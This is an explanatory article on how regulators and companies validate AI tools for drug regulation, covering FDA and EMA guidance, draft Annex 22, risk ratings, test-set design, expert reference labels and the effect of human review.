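# Validating AI tools for drug regulation: human review, agreement with experts and accuracy thresholds

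## Which decisions AI tools support in drug regulation, and what validation means

Through drug regulation, governments decide which medicines companies may sell and require those companies to show that each medicine is safe, works, and is made to a consistent quality. Much of the daily work consists of experts reading application files, tissue slides from trials, reports of side effects, and records of production problems. Machine-learning software now does part of that reading, usually with a human expert formally making the decision.

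Validating an AI tool means gathering evidence, against criteria set before the test, that it performs as intended in a particular job. The idea predates AI and comes from manufacturing. What validation has to cover now depends on who is making the decision and what the decision is.

### Who decides what

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medicines in the United States, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates many applications on behalf of the whole European Union. Their assessors, the qualified experts who make or recommend the decision, review the file a company submits. An AI tool can sort applications for generic medicines into high and low risk, so that assessors spend their time where a mistake would have the most serious consequences.

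Sponsors, the companies or people who run trials and apply for approval, submit the evidence. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page counts more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes a realistic hypothetical case. A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. The model's prediction alone would determine whether a participant stays in hospital.

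FDA's second hypothetical example concerns a manufacturer's decision to release batches of an injectable drug in multidose vials. A camera system with an AI model checks the fill level of every vial. Before release, staff also independently measure the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model is not the only check.

In pharmacovigilance, safety teams assess reports of adverse events once a medicine is on the market. The basic unit is the individual case safety report, which records one patient's suspected reaction. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), lists the steps in handling a report: collection, triage, data entry, quality review and medical assessment, followed by transfer to other databases. An AI tool can do the triage and put serious reports first. Regulators are exploring such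 tools too. EMA (2026) named seven emerging uses in the European network's own search for new risks, including triage of serious reports, literature screening and data extraction from reports.

These jobs differ in how serious the consequences of a wrong output are and in whether anything else would catch the error. FDA bases its assessment of a model's risk on these two factors. If a model misjudges a vial, the batch sample may still reveal the error, but a trial participant it misjudges may have the reaction at home.

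### What validation meant before AI

Drug manufacturers have long validated sterilisers, filling lines and cleaning procedures. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which 57 medicines authorities align their inspection standards, has just revised its handbook on validation. *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), in force since 1 October, defines prospective validation as documented evidence, from a pre-planned protocol, that a process or piece of equipment "does what it purports to do". Acceptance criteria are the criteria a team sets before testing. The order matters because a team that sees its results first can nearly always find a criterion that those results meet.

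Qualification is the same discipline applied to premises, equipment and systems, and its testing has three stages:

- In installation qualification, staff verify that the equipment matches its specifications and that someone has installed it correctly.
- In operational qualification, they verify that it works as intended across the whole range of conditions they expect.
- In performance qualification, they verify that it performs effectively and reproducibly in normal use, with real production material or a proven substitute.

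The last stage should run long enough to include ordinary disturbances, such as stoppages, staff changes and people opening refrigerator doors. PIC/S expects more work when the risk is higher, so an autoclave needs more than a machine that puts leaflets into boxes.

The handbook leaves computer systems to Annex 11 of the guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines consistently. The three stages still suit conventional software reasonably well, because a programmer wrote the rule, a tester can compare it with the requirement, and the same input gives the same output each time. WHO (2019) also includes computer system components in its definition of installation qualification.

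Software that learns from data is harder to validate because nobody wrote its rules. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company's tool that read descriptions of production incidents and proposed a risk class for each. The tool was trained on data from a site that makes sterile products, then used at a packaging site. It relied on words from its training data, such as "sterile", and when these were missing it scored every incident medium or low, although some should have been high. The quality team approved each classification because each looked reasonable on its own. The pattern became clear only when Bhandari and the client compared several months of results by site. This is one consultant's account of one client, without counts, so it can't show how often this happens.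 But it does show a difficulty for operational qualification, because specifying the range of incident descriptions a factory might produce is much harder than specifying the temperature range of an autoclave. A test on the first site's data would have missed the problem.

Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, are also harder to validate because they may answer the same question differently on different runs. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, testing that question once will usually produce a pass, even though one user in ten will get the wrong answer. FDA suggests repeatability and reproducibility studies to help quantify this kind of uncertainty.

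Manufacturers are used to variation. Tablets vary in weight, and engineers summarise the spread with an index called Ppk. According to PIC/S, a process with a Ppk of 1.0 puts 99.73% of its output within specification. Tablet weights usually scatter around a target in a way that an engineer can model. The errors at the packaging site, however, all fell in one group of cases and pointed the same way, and an overall average would have hidden them.

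A model that passes its test may perform worse later. The FDA warns of data drift, where the inputs a model receives in use start to differ from its training data, and of models that keep modifying themselves after release.

Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" for a step during development in which they compare versions of a model and adjust it. FDA calls this step "tuning" and avoids calling it "validation". A supplier's "validation accuracy" may therefore come from data that helped to shape the model, which makes it weak evidence of how the model will perform on new cases.

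### Counting right and wrong answers

A learned classifier will get some cases wrong, so the evidence consists of counts of its right and wrong answers. These counts are usually shown in a confusion matrix, a table that compares the tool's answers with the correct ones. In the invented example below, a tool sorts 200 applications for generic medicines.

| | Truly high risk | Truly low risk | Total |
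|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags as high risk | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Tool leaves unflagged | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The tool is right on 34 + 144 = 178 of 200 applications, or 89%. A tool that never flagged anything would be useless but still right on 160, or 80%, so it helps to read the columns separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly high-risk cases that the tool flags, here 34 of 40, or 85%. Specificity is the share of truly low-risk cases that it leaves unflagged, here 144 of 160, or 90%. The six applications at the bottom left are the more worrying errors, because these high-risk files could get a light review. The 16 at the top right take up some of the assessors' time.

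In those column headings, "truly" means according to the reference standard, the set of answers that a test treats as correct. Independent experts usually set these answers and then resolve their differences. Someone can measure the volume of a vial, but no instrument measures the risk of an application. If the experts misjudge ten files, the table will count some of their errors as the tool's and hide some of the tool's own. FDA therefore wants sponsors to describe how they produced the reference answers and how well that method performs.

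The matrix also scores the tool by itself, which may not be what matters. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person decides each case after seeing the tool's output. For example, the assessor sees "low risk", opens the file and agrees or disagrees. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the tool produces results on its own and a person checks or supervises them. For example, the 150 unflagged applications might go straight into a fast lane while a team leader reviews some of them each month. With a human in the loop, the six missed files become six errors only if the assessor misses them too, but the assessor may also overrule the tool where it was right. FDA therefore wants sponsors to evaluate the "human-AI team" when a human is in the loop. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), a joint text with FDA, likewise calls for assessing the complete system,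 including how human and AI interact.

### The governing texts

Four documents come up whenever people discuss how to validate these tools. As of December 2026, none of them binds anyone.

| Text | Who wrote it | What it covers | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | FDA | AI that produces information or data to support decisions on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality | None; companies may use another approach that satisfies the law | Draft at the latest official listing, July 2026 |
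| EMA–FDA principles, January 2026 | EMA and FDA | AI that generates or analyses evidence, from nonclinical studies to manufacturing and use after approval | None; ten short principles | Published |
| PIC/S's *Annex 22*, July 2025 | European Commission and PIC/S | AI models in the manufacture of medicines and active substances, in uses with direct impact on patients, quality or data integrity | None while a draft; the final text would join the GMP guide | Draft, under revision |
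| CIOMS report, December 2025 | Experts from regulators, industry and academia | AI in pharmacovigilance | None; an expert consensus | Published |

FDA's text does not cover drug discovery, or internal uses such as allocating staff or drafting a submission, so long as these don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Draft Annex 22 applies only to models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. PIC/S would exclude all other models, including language models, from critical manufacturing work, though EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* workshop in the summer of 2026 reopened discussion of that exclusion. None of the four texts offers much guidance to a regulator that wants to sort its own incoming applications. FDA addresses sponsors and other outside parties, Annex 22 covers factories, CIOMS covers safety monitoring, and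 the joint principles are too general to settle how to do it.

FDA's guidance still appears to be a draft. FDA's own page described it as one in June 2026, and the US health department's database did the same in July. FDA explains that the word "should" in the guidance indicates a suggestion. The joint principles carry even less weight. *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, from the law firm McGuireWoods, describes them as a signal of future guidance rather than formal industry guidance.

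Annex 22 has moved more slowly than planned. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, EMA expected a final document by the end of the year, but on 4 November it was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The PIC/S news page, which runs to 12 November, does not mention its adoption. Until Annex 22 is adopted, manufacturers work under Annex 11, which was last substantively updated in 2011 and, as European Pharmaceutical Review points out, was not written with machine learning in mind.

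The FDA draft, the joint principles and draft Annex 22 set no numerical accuracy threshold. FDA wants stricter acceptance criteria for riskier models but gives no figures. The CIOMS group decided against a prescriptive document because the field moves too fast, and its summary leaves people to define acceptable performance in advance for each task. When industry associations asked for practical, operational guidance in February 2026, European regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context.

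Draft Annex 22 comes closest to setting a numerical threshold. It requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. If inspectors on a line now catch 92 of every 100 defective vials, the model has to catch at least 92. A manufacturer that has never measured its inspectors' performance must do so before it can set the criterion.

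## Defining the tool's use, the human's role and the risk

The context of use is a written statement of what a tool does, which decision it supports, what inputs it takes and what role the human has. It determines the test cases, the pass mark and the reviewers' training. For example, a manufacturer that wants a camera model to match its inspectors' rate of 92 in 100 has to decide and record which vials and defects count, and who acts when the model raises an alarm.

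### Writing a statement that a test can contradict

An agency might describe its sorting tool in terms too vague to test: "The tool helps assessors prioritise applications for generic medicines, with a human in the loop." This would be true even if the tool missed half the high-risk applications or an assessor clicked "accept" two hundred times in a row. The invented statement below describes the same tool in a form that someone can test.

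| Element | Testable wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this new application need a full assessment, or is a shorter one enough? |
| Inputs | Complete electronic applications in English, for tablets and capsules only; no scanned pages |
| Output | "High risk", "low risk" or "undecided", with the passages that support the answer |
| Users | Assessors who have completed at least 50 assessments of generic medicines |
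| Decision influenced | How deeply the agency reviews the file, but not whether it approves the medicine |
| Other evidence | The factory's inspection record, which the tool does not receive |
| Prohibited uses | Sorting injectable medicines; refusing an application |
| Human's task | Before accepting "low risk", read the inspection record and the study comparing the generic with the original, then record a risk class and a reason |
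| Disagreements | A senior assessor decides whenever the assessor and the tool differ |

Most of these rows can be turned directly into checks. The inputs row determines which files belong in the test set, and a tester can submit a scanned file to see whether the software rejects it. The agency can use its own logs to check whether assessors opened the inspection record before they accepted "low risk". The row on other evidence is there because FDA wants the statement to specify whether anything besides the model's output will inform the decision, and the answer affects the risk rating.

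Inputs need the most careful definition. In draft Annex 22, PIC/S wants manufacturers to characterise the data a model will receive, including rare variations, and to divide them into subgroups by factors such as site, equipment or type of defect. An expert in the process is responsible for the description, which the manufacturer must approve before acceptance testing starts. The tool trained on data from a sterile site, for example, misjudged incidents at a packaging site. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the client now requires a formal change and an assessment before the tool is used at any site missing from its training data. Listing the sites in the context of use would have revealed the gap before the tool received its first packaging incident.

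*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, also recommends that teams write down their assumptions about human oversight. (An agent is software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal.) For the sorting tool, a team might assume that no assessor handles more than 20 files a day. If the agency later doubles the load, it has changed the context of use even though the software is the same.

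A written ban is not enough to prevent prohibited uses. Burugupalli and colleagues rate an agent on what it could plausibly do with its credentials, tools and network connections if a control failed, even where the official workflow rules that out. If the sorting tool's account can change a file's status in the agency's database, removing that permission offers much more protection than a written ban on refusing applications.

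### FDA's seven steps and the risk rating

Defining the context of use is the second of seven steps in the FDA draft. FDA illustrates only the first three steps, partly with Drug A, whose sponsor wants to use a model to identify which trial participants can go home after a dose.

1. Define the question of interest. The sponsor asks which participants run a low enough risk to leave hospital.
2. Define the context of use. The sponsor states the model's role, which is to sort participants by risk, and its scope, which is to decide alone who stays.
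3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility, meaning trust in its performance for this particular use, based on evidence. The plan covers the model, the data that shaped it and the test. The sponsor explains how it kept the test data separate, for example by taking them from a different trial, and gives a confidence interval (the range of values that the data leave plausible) for every performance estimate.
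5. Carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with FDA.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan. The sponsor discusses with FDA whether to submit the report or keep it ready for an inspection.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk in step 3 is the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision with a bad outcome. FDA assesses it by combining two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence informing the decision. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong, and FDA recommends considering both its severity and its probability.

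For Drug A, the model's influence is high because nothing else informs the choice, and the consequence of an error is high because a patient wrongly discharged could die. The model risk is therefore high. FDA gives no scores or cut-offs for these ratings and leaves them to the judgement of the sponsor, the agency and subject experts.

A sponsor has good reason to argue for a lower risk rating, since the rating determines how much work follows. FDA may request only minimal information about some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may request everything on its list and more. The sponsor can't do much about decision consequence, because FDA defines it by the question, regardless of how anyone uses a model to answer it. For example, wrongly discharging a patient is equally dangerous whether a model or a doctor made the decision. The sponsor can reduce the other factor, the model's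 influence, by adding other evidence.

In FDA's example of a camera model that checks the fill volume of drug vials, a wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But a sample from each batch is also tested for volume, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and its overall risk as medium.

Rating the camera's influence as low seems fair for some faults but too generous for others. Suppose the camera passes 50 underfilled vials in a batch of 10,000, and staff measure 20 vials. If a drifting pump has underfilled the whole batch, the first measurement will probably reveal it. If only those 50 scattered vials are short, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is about 10%. The sample is independent evidence about the batch, but very weak evidence about any single vial. A team that claims low influence should therefore name the errors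 that its other evidence would detect.

If the evidence at step 7 is too weak for the risk, FDA says the sponsor can bring in other evidence to lower the model's influence, test more rigorously, add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the context of use. Adding a human reviewer will often be the quickest of these options, and its value depends on what the reviewer gets to see.

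### Dividing the work between tool and person

CIOMS describes a continuum from tools that do preparatory work for a human who decides, to almost fully automated systems whose quality a human checks. A tool's position on this continuum affects the cost of review and which errors reviewers can catch.

The invented sorting tool from the previous section illustrates the differences. Among 200 applications, it missed six high-risk files and raised 16 false alarms. In this example, an assessor needs 30 minutes to judge a file's risk unaided, 15 minutes with the tool's answer on the screen, and five minutes to reconsider a judgement after seeing that answer. Sorting all 200 files without the tool takes 100 hours. The table counts only sorting time, not the later full assessments.

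| Arrangement | Hours for 200 files | Tool errors a person can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor judges first, then sees the output | 117 | Any that the assessor's own judgement contradicts |
| Assessor sees the output at once | 50 | Those that look wrong against the parts of the file the assessor still reads |
| Tool acts as second reader and raises only disagreements | 111 | Any that differ from the assessor's finished judgement |
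| Tool sorts, and only flagged files reach a person | 25 | The 16 false alarms, but none of the six misses |
| Person supervises a random sample of 20 files | 10 | Only those that fall in the sample |

When the assessor judges first, the tool can't influence the initial reading. The agency also gets a running record of its assessors' unaided conclusions, which it can use to evaluate both them and the tool. However, sorting takes longer than it would without a tool, so this arrangement only makes sense if the agency wants better decisions rather than faster ones. The record should include the assessor's answers before and after seeing the tool's, because an assessor who was right at first may switch to the tool's wrong answer.

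In this example, showing the output immediately halves the time, entirely because the assessor reads less. The quality team that approved the packaging site's misclassified incidents worked this way. Burugupalli and colleagues make the related point that a person who reviews at the end of the process can reject an implausible recommendation, but can't tell that the software missed a document earlier unless the screen shows it.

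With the tool as second reader, the assessor finishes the file alone and the software then compares its answer with the assessor's. A colleague checks only the files where the two differ. This is the safest way to introduce a tool of uncertain quality, because its six misses do no damage unless the assessor missed the same files. Its weakness is false alarms. If the assessors made no mistakes, the tool's answer would differ from theirs on 22 files, which would take 11 hours to check, and every alert would be wrong. After a few months of false alarms, colleagues may start dismissing alerts, including the occasional correct one.

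Sending only flagged files to a person saves 75 hours, but nobody opens the six high-risk files that the tool called low risk. Adding an "undecided" class helps somewhat. PIC/S suggests in clause 9.2 of draft Annex 22 that a model might return this answer when its confidence is very low, and CIOMS mentions tools that pass difficult cases to a specialist. If the sorting tool also sent 20 uncertain files to assessors, the total would rise to 35 hours, and the assessors could catch any of the six that were among them. This depends on the tool reporting low confidence when it is wrong. A model that treats the absence of the word "sterile" as a sign of low risk might misclassify a file with high confidence.

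Checking a sample of files is the cheapest form of supervision, but the weakest at catching errors in individual cases. A random sample of 20 files has a 47% chance of including at least one of the six misses, and by the time the supervisor finds it, the agency may already have given the file a light review. Samples are better for detecting patterns of error, provided that someone keeps them and compares them over time. CIOMS cautions that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones, so supervision can become harder as a tool becomes more accurate.

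An agency can change the arrangement it starts with. CIOMS describes beginning with a high share of human review, then reducing it as the tool performs well on indicators the organisation chose in advance. The agency could have assessors judge every file first for three months, then consider sending them only the flagged files. It could check its records from those months to see how many high-risk files it would have missed by doing so. The change would also alter the assessors' task, so the agency would need to revise the context of use and reconsider the risk rating.

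### How much credit a reviewer should earn

Suppose the sponsor of Drug A responds to a high risk rating by adding a doctor who signs every discharge, and then wants to test the model less. Whether the sponsor can do so depends on how human review counts in the risk assessment, which differs between the FDA draft, draft Annex 22 and VITAL.

Under the FDA draft, the doctor could lower the model's influence by supplying "additional types of evidence", for example by examining the participant or ordering another blood test. A doctor who only reads "low risk" on a screen and signs adds no evidence, but the two arrangements may look identical on paper. The draft has no explicit rule for distinguishing them. It expects sponsors to evaluate the human and the model as a team, but only in step 4, after the risk rating has determined how demanding that evaluation must be. A sponsor could therefore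 use the doctor's involvement to justify a lower risk rating, and then face a less demanding test of whether that involvement justified the rating. Interactive feedback from FDA on the rating may prevent this if the reviewers ask what the doctor will look at. A similar problem could arise in pharmacovigilance, where CIOMS allows organisations to take existing human oversight into account when they assess a tool's risk.

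Draft Annex 22 would not apply to a trial, but its reasoning could easily be applied to one. Clause 3.3 covers models that inform an operator's decision "where the effort to test such model has been diminished". For these models, PIC/S wants the manufacturer to write the operator's responsibility into the intended use, and to monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any manual process. Clause 10.5 also calls for records of the process. Every output may also need a review or test, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the manufacturer has tested the model.

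In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari reads the two clauses as saying that the manufacturer may test the model less if it makes the person a documented and monitored part of the process. Bhandari considers the human side harder, since most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

Testing a tool less because an expert reviews its output is reasonable in some settings. A factory with 30 serious incidents a year would need many years to collect a large test set, and a careful expert who examines every output may be the best protection available. Unlike the FDA draft, Clause 3.3 also treats the reviewer's performance as something to monitor for as long as the tool is in use.

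But the clauses don't specify how much the manufacturer may reduce model testing, or how many of the model's errors the operator must catch to justify the reduction. Consistency is a poor measure of how many errors an operator catches, because an operator who approves everything is perfectly consistent. Records are also a poor measure unless someone compares them, as the packaging site showed.

The wording may still change, as Annex 22 is expected to be published in early 2027, according to minutes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026). If the final text relaxes the exclusion of language models, clause 3.3 will probably matter more, because such models would be hard to test exhaustively and manufacturers would be tempted to rely on reviewers.

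Burugupalli and colleagues, most of them from AstraZeneca, the research-services company IQVIA and the chipmaker NVIDIA, reverse the order. They rate the risk of a use before counting any controls, and that rating determines how thoroughly the team must validate the system. Human review is one of the controls, so the team has to validate it as part of the workflow. The team assesses the remaining risk only after this validation. They consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. For Drug A, the doctor would have to see the laboratory values and be able to overrule the model before the participant leaves.

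Their rating is a product of four numbers:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The base score, A, runs from 1, for retrieving text, to 10, for a system that changes its own decision rules as it learns. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency run from 1 to 1.5, and are higher when an action is harder to undo or an output is harder to explain. The multiplier for patient impact runs from 1, for no plausible impact, to 3, for direct patient care or a safety-critical action. A result below 5 is low risk, 5 to just under 10 is moderate, 10 to just under 20 is high, and 20 or more is "very high" or "critical".

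One worked example is an AstraZeneca system that studies how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. It breaks a research question into steps, defines a group of patients, queries databases, runs the statistics and writes a report. Burugupalli and colleagues give it a base score of 8 because it plans and pursues a goal. Its analyses are easy to reject and rerun, and it leaves a record that others can reconstruct, so the multipliers for these two factors are both 1. It affects patients only indirectly, through the company's development strategy, so the last multiplier is 1.25. The result is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, or "high". People approve the question, the patient group, the analysis plan and the report, but these approvals do not reduce the score.

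The multipliers are illustrative. Burugupalli and colleagues chose them to spread the examples across the categories, and did not derive them from data on failures. A score of 10 is also exactly on the boundary of "high". When they tried a narrower set of multipliers, with 1.1 for indirect patient impact, the same system scored 8.8 and fell to "moderate". Three of their four examples dropped a category in this check. Multiplying the scores is also questionable, since nobody has shown that a system with a base score of 8 is twice as risky as one with a 4. Burugupalli and colleagues plan a 12- to 18-month evaluation that may measure whether independent validators assign the same category.

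Under a separate rule, a use that involves direct patient care or a safety-critical action must be rated at least "very high", even if its calculated score would give a lower rating, and "critical" if its base score is 7 or more. The Drug A model is simpler than the agents the framework was designed for, but the rule is easy to apply to it. If the model decided by itself which patients go home, its base score would be about 7, because it would be carrying out actions within agreed limits, and its use would therefore be rated "critical".

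The scheme has a gap, because adding the doctor's signature could lower the base score from 7 to 5 before anyone has tested the doctor. The scale gives a 5 to software that advises a human who decides. With the two other multipliers at their lowest, the result would be 5 × 3 = 15, which is only "high", but the rule on patient care raises it to "very high". The signature therefore lowers the final rating by one category, and the model still needs extensive testing.

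Of the three approaches, VITAL guards best against using a signature to excuse weak testing, mainly because of the order of its steps. Clause 3.3 guards against this least, since it allows for reduced testing without requiring proof that the operator catches the model's errors. The FDA draft falls in between, and its protection depends largely on how strictly its reviewers interpret "evidence".

A team can follow VITAL's order without using its multipliers. The sponsor of Drug A would rate influence and consequence as if there were no doctor, and set the depth of model testing by that rating. It would then test the doctor and the model together on past participants whose outcomes are known. If the doctor stops one in ten of the model's dangerous discharges, the sponsor can count only that tenth as prevented by the doctor's review and has to deal with the rest by other means.

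## Building the test set and the expert reference

The sponsor of Drug A can check its model against what happened to past participants. Most tools in drug regulation offer no such check, so experts have to supply the answers. The work goes in this order:

1. Describe the range of inputs that the context of use allows.
2. Name the subgroups in which the tool might behave differently.
3. Draw cases from every subgroup.
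4. Lock the cases away from the people who develop the tool.
5. Have at least two experts label each case without seeing the tool's output or each other's answers.
6. Resolve their differences by a rule written beforehand, and keep the original answers.
7. Freeze the labels, and only then run the tool.

### Drawing the cases

Section 5 of draft Annex 22 covers manufacturers' test data, and a regulator could adopt most of it. PIC/S wants the test data to represent the full range of the intended use, including rare variations, with enough cases to measure performance in each subgroup. Under the draft, the team also records why it chose these cases, specifies in advance how any data will be processed, and justifies every case it leaves out.

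The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected that people could read "full sample space" as a demand to test every possible input. The objection is fair, but a list of subgroups is manageable. For the hypothetical sorting tool, the list might include tablets, capsules and first-time applicants. If only six of the last 200 files came from first-time applicants, a simple random sample would provide very little evidence of how the tool handles them.

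The usual remedy is an enriched sample, in which the team deliberately takes more of the rare cases. Chalabianloo, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing adverse drug reaction data quality in Canada*, did this with software that tidies the medicine names in Canada's database of suspected side effects. People who report side effects write things like "metformn", and the software looks for the standard name. It found one for 44,034 of 46,585 distinct names, or 94.5%. A random sample of 200 would have contained about 11 unmatched names, so the team took 101 matched and 99 unmatched ones instead. Two pharmacists, blind to the software's decision, judged whether the original and standard names meant the same medicine. The published rates correspond to these counts:

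| | Both pharmacists said "same medicine" | They did not | Sample | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a match | 99 | 2 | 101 | 44,034 |
| Software found none | 29 | 70 | 99 | 2,551 |

Chalabianloo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 77% (99 of 128) and a specificity of 97% (70 of 72). These figures hold only for the sample. In the database, matched names outnumber unmatched ones by 17 to 1.

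Reweighting the results means dividing each group's real size by its size in the sample. Each matched name in the sample stands for 44,034 ÷ 101, or about 436 names, and each unmatched one for 2,551 ÷ 99, or about 26. Multiplying the four cells by these weights gives roughly 43,162 correct matches, 872 false matches, 747 missed names and 1,804 correct non-matches.

| | In the sample | Reweighted to the database |
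|---|---|---|
| Share of the software's matches that are right | 98% | 98% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 98% |
| Specificity | 97% | 67% |

So the software misses far fewer names than the paper suggests, but it also wrongly matches about a third of the names it should leave unmatched. The first row doesn't change because it compares cases that got the same answer from the software, and the team sampled by that answer. If the team had sampled by the true answer instead, the first row would have needed correcting, but sensitivity and specificity would not.

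This calculation assumes random draws within each group, which the paper does not state. Reweighting also magnifies chance error, because each of the two false matches counts 436 times. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 93.1% to 99.5%, which corresponds to a specificity of about 37% to 88%. A precise estimate of specificity would require many more matched names in the sample.

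The team also has to decide which frequencies to use as weights. The database figures above count each distinct name once, but a safety team searching for side effects works with reports, and a common name can appear in thousands of them. For that use, each name should be weighted by the number of reports it appears in.

### Locking the cases away

Under section 6 of draft Annex 22, the manufacturer either collects the test data after development ends or splits them off before training starts. If it splits them off, developers must never have had access to them. PIC/S wants access to the test data controlled, every access and change logged, and no copies kept elsewhere. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the same model. If a company is too small to keep these roles separate, such staff may work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data.

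ISPE accepts the principle but finds the detail "very difficult to apply in practice", and suggests cutting the opening clause to its first sentence. Its redraft of the later clauses still keeps the access log and the ban on copies, and extends the separation of staff in both directions. Small companies will struggle with some of these requirements, but the first sentence alone, which says that nobody may develop a model on its test data, would leave an inspector with no specific controls or records to check.

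Information about the test names can leak into a tool even when the test set is kept in locked storage. The Canadian team wrote special rules by hand for names on which earlier versions had failed, then drew the 200 test names from the same database. This is acceptable if the goal is to clean up that one list, but it is weaker evidence of how the tool will handle names that people write next year, for which nobody has written rules yet.

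Repeated testing causes a similar problem, which is why PIC/S also wants a record of how many times the team has used each test set. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) describes software that pulls facts such as endpoints and visit schedules out of trial protocols. An early version scored 69.6% on 23 protocols. After changes to the models, prompts and retrieval, a later version scored 87.8% on the same 23. Much of that gain is probably real, since the later models were much stronger, but some of it may come from fitting the system to these documents.

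Even a perfect access log cannot show that a large language model has never seen the test data, because the log covers only the user's own staff and the supplier trained the model on a vast body of text that the user cannot inspect. Draft Annex 22 avoids this problem only by excluding such models from critical work. The 23 protocols came from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that also lists many trials' sponsors, phases and endpoints in structured fields. The models may therefore have seen both the documents and some of the answers during training.

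A team has a few ways to reduce this doubt:

- It can use files written after the supplier finished training the model, provided that the supplier gives a date and the version stays fixed.
- It can use files that were never public. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, did so with interviews about AI policy in India. Regulators have plenty of confidential files, but need a contract that stops the supplier from training on them.
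- It can change a detail, such as a shelf life from 24 months to 18, and see whether the model reports the new figure or the familiar one.

None of these proves independence. For example, a generic company's file may closely resemble public documents about the original medicine. If a model does much better on old public files than on new confidential ones of similar difficulty, the team should trust only the score on the new files.

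### Labelling without seeing the tool's answer

PIC/S asks for a labelling process that ensures "a very high degree of correctness", such as independent verification by several experts. In practice, that means at least two assessors work alone, without seeing the tool's output or each other's answers. The software should save each judgement, with a reason and a page reference, before anyone discusses it.

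Teams are most tempted to drop the ban on seeing the tool's output, because checking an answer looks quicker than producing one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect of seeing a tool's output in a pre-registered experiment with 410 online workers. The workers labelled quotes from community conversations with themes, such as a speaker's reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others first saw suggestions from a language model.

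GPT-4's average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though its answers were the same in both comparisons. The score for Llama, a second model, rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. One theme, basing decisions on data, appeared in 4 quotes in the unaided labels and in 19 in the labels made with GPT-4's help.

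The usual quality checks would have missed this. Workers who saw suggestions passed the comprehension questions about as often as the others, and felt more confident. They also agreed with each other more, which normally counts as a sign of good labels. They weren't faster, but that may be because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

Limited evidence from Choi and colleagues suggests that experts, like these crowdworkers on a subjective task, are swayed by a model's suggestions. Four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews, with and without suggestions from GPT-4. Of the model's topic assignments, 44% were right when measured against the unaided labels and 71% when measured against the assisted ones. The experts worked more than twice as fast with help. Four people and four documents are too few to estimate the size of the effect for assessors.

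Part of the effect may be that the suggestions helped people notice things they would have missed, and neither experiment rules this out. But a team can't tell from the assisted labels whether this happened, because the labels were influenced by the same tool they are used to score. If experts need help to find everything, they can label unaided first, save the result, and then look at suggestions from a different system.

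### When a model drafts the reference

Babaeipour and colleagues had hundreds of facts to label in protocols, some more than 100 pages long, and judged full manual labelling by several experts impractical. They started with three candidate answers for each item: one from a human annotator, one from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3. They then gave GPT-5 the protocol and the candidates in random order, with their sources hidden. GPT-5 chose or wrote a final answer and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.

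Two human experts checked some of the labels. They split the 40 items with the lowest confidence between them and confirmed 35. Both also reviewed 24 items from a random sample of the rest and confirmed all 24. Babaeipour and colleagues estimate from this that their labels are about as accurate as fully manual, double-blind labelling.

The figures show that GPT-5 rarely gave an answer that an expert reader would reject, and that even its least confident answers were usually acceptable. The review would also have exposed a badly broken process. But the figures don't support the comparison with double-blind labelling, because nobody did any. The experts reviewed finished answers, the same condition that inflated agreement in the two anchoring experiments. Reviewing finished answers is also a poor way to find omissions, because a reader can easily confirm that four listed side effects appear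 in a protocol without noticing that a fifth is missing from the list.

The sample is also small. If 12% of the labels were wrong, experts who recognised every wrong label would still find none in a random sample of 24 about one time in 20. Each low-confidence item had only one reader, so agreement between experts can't be measured on the items where it was most in doubt.

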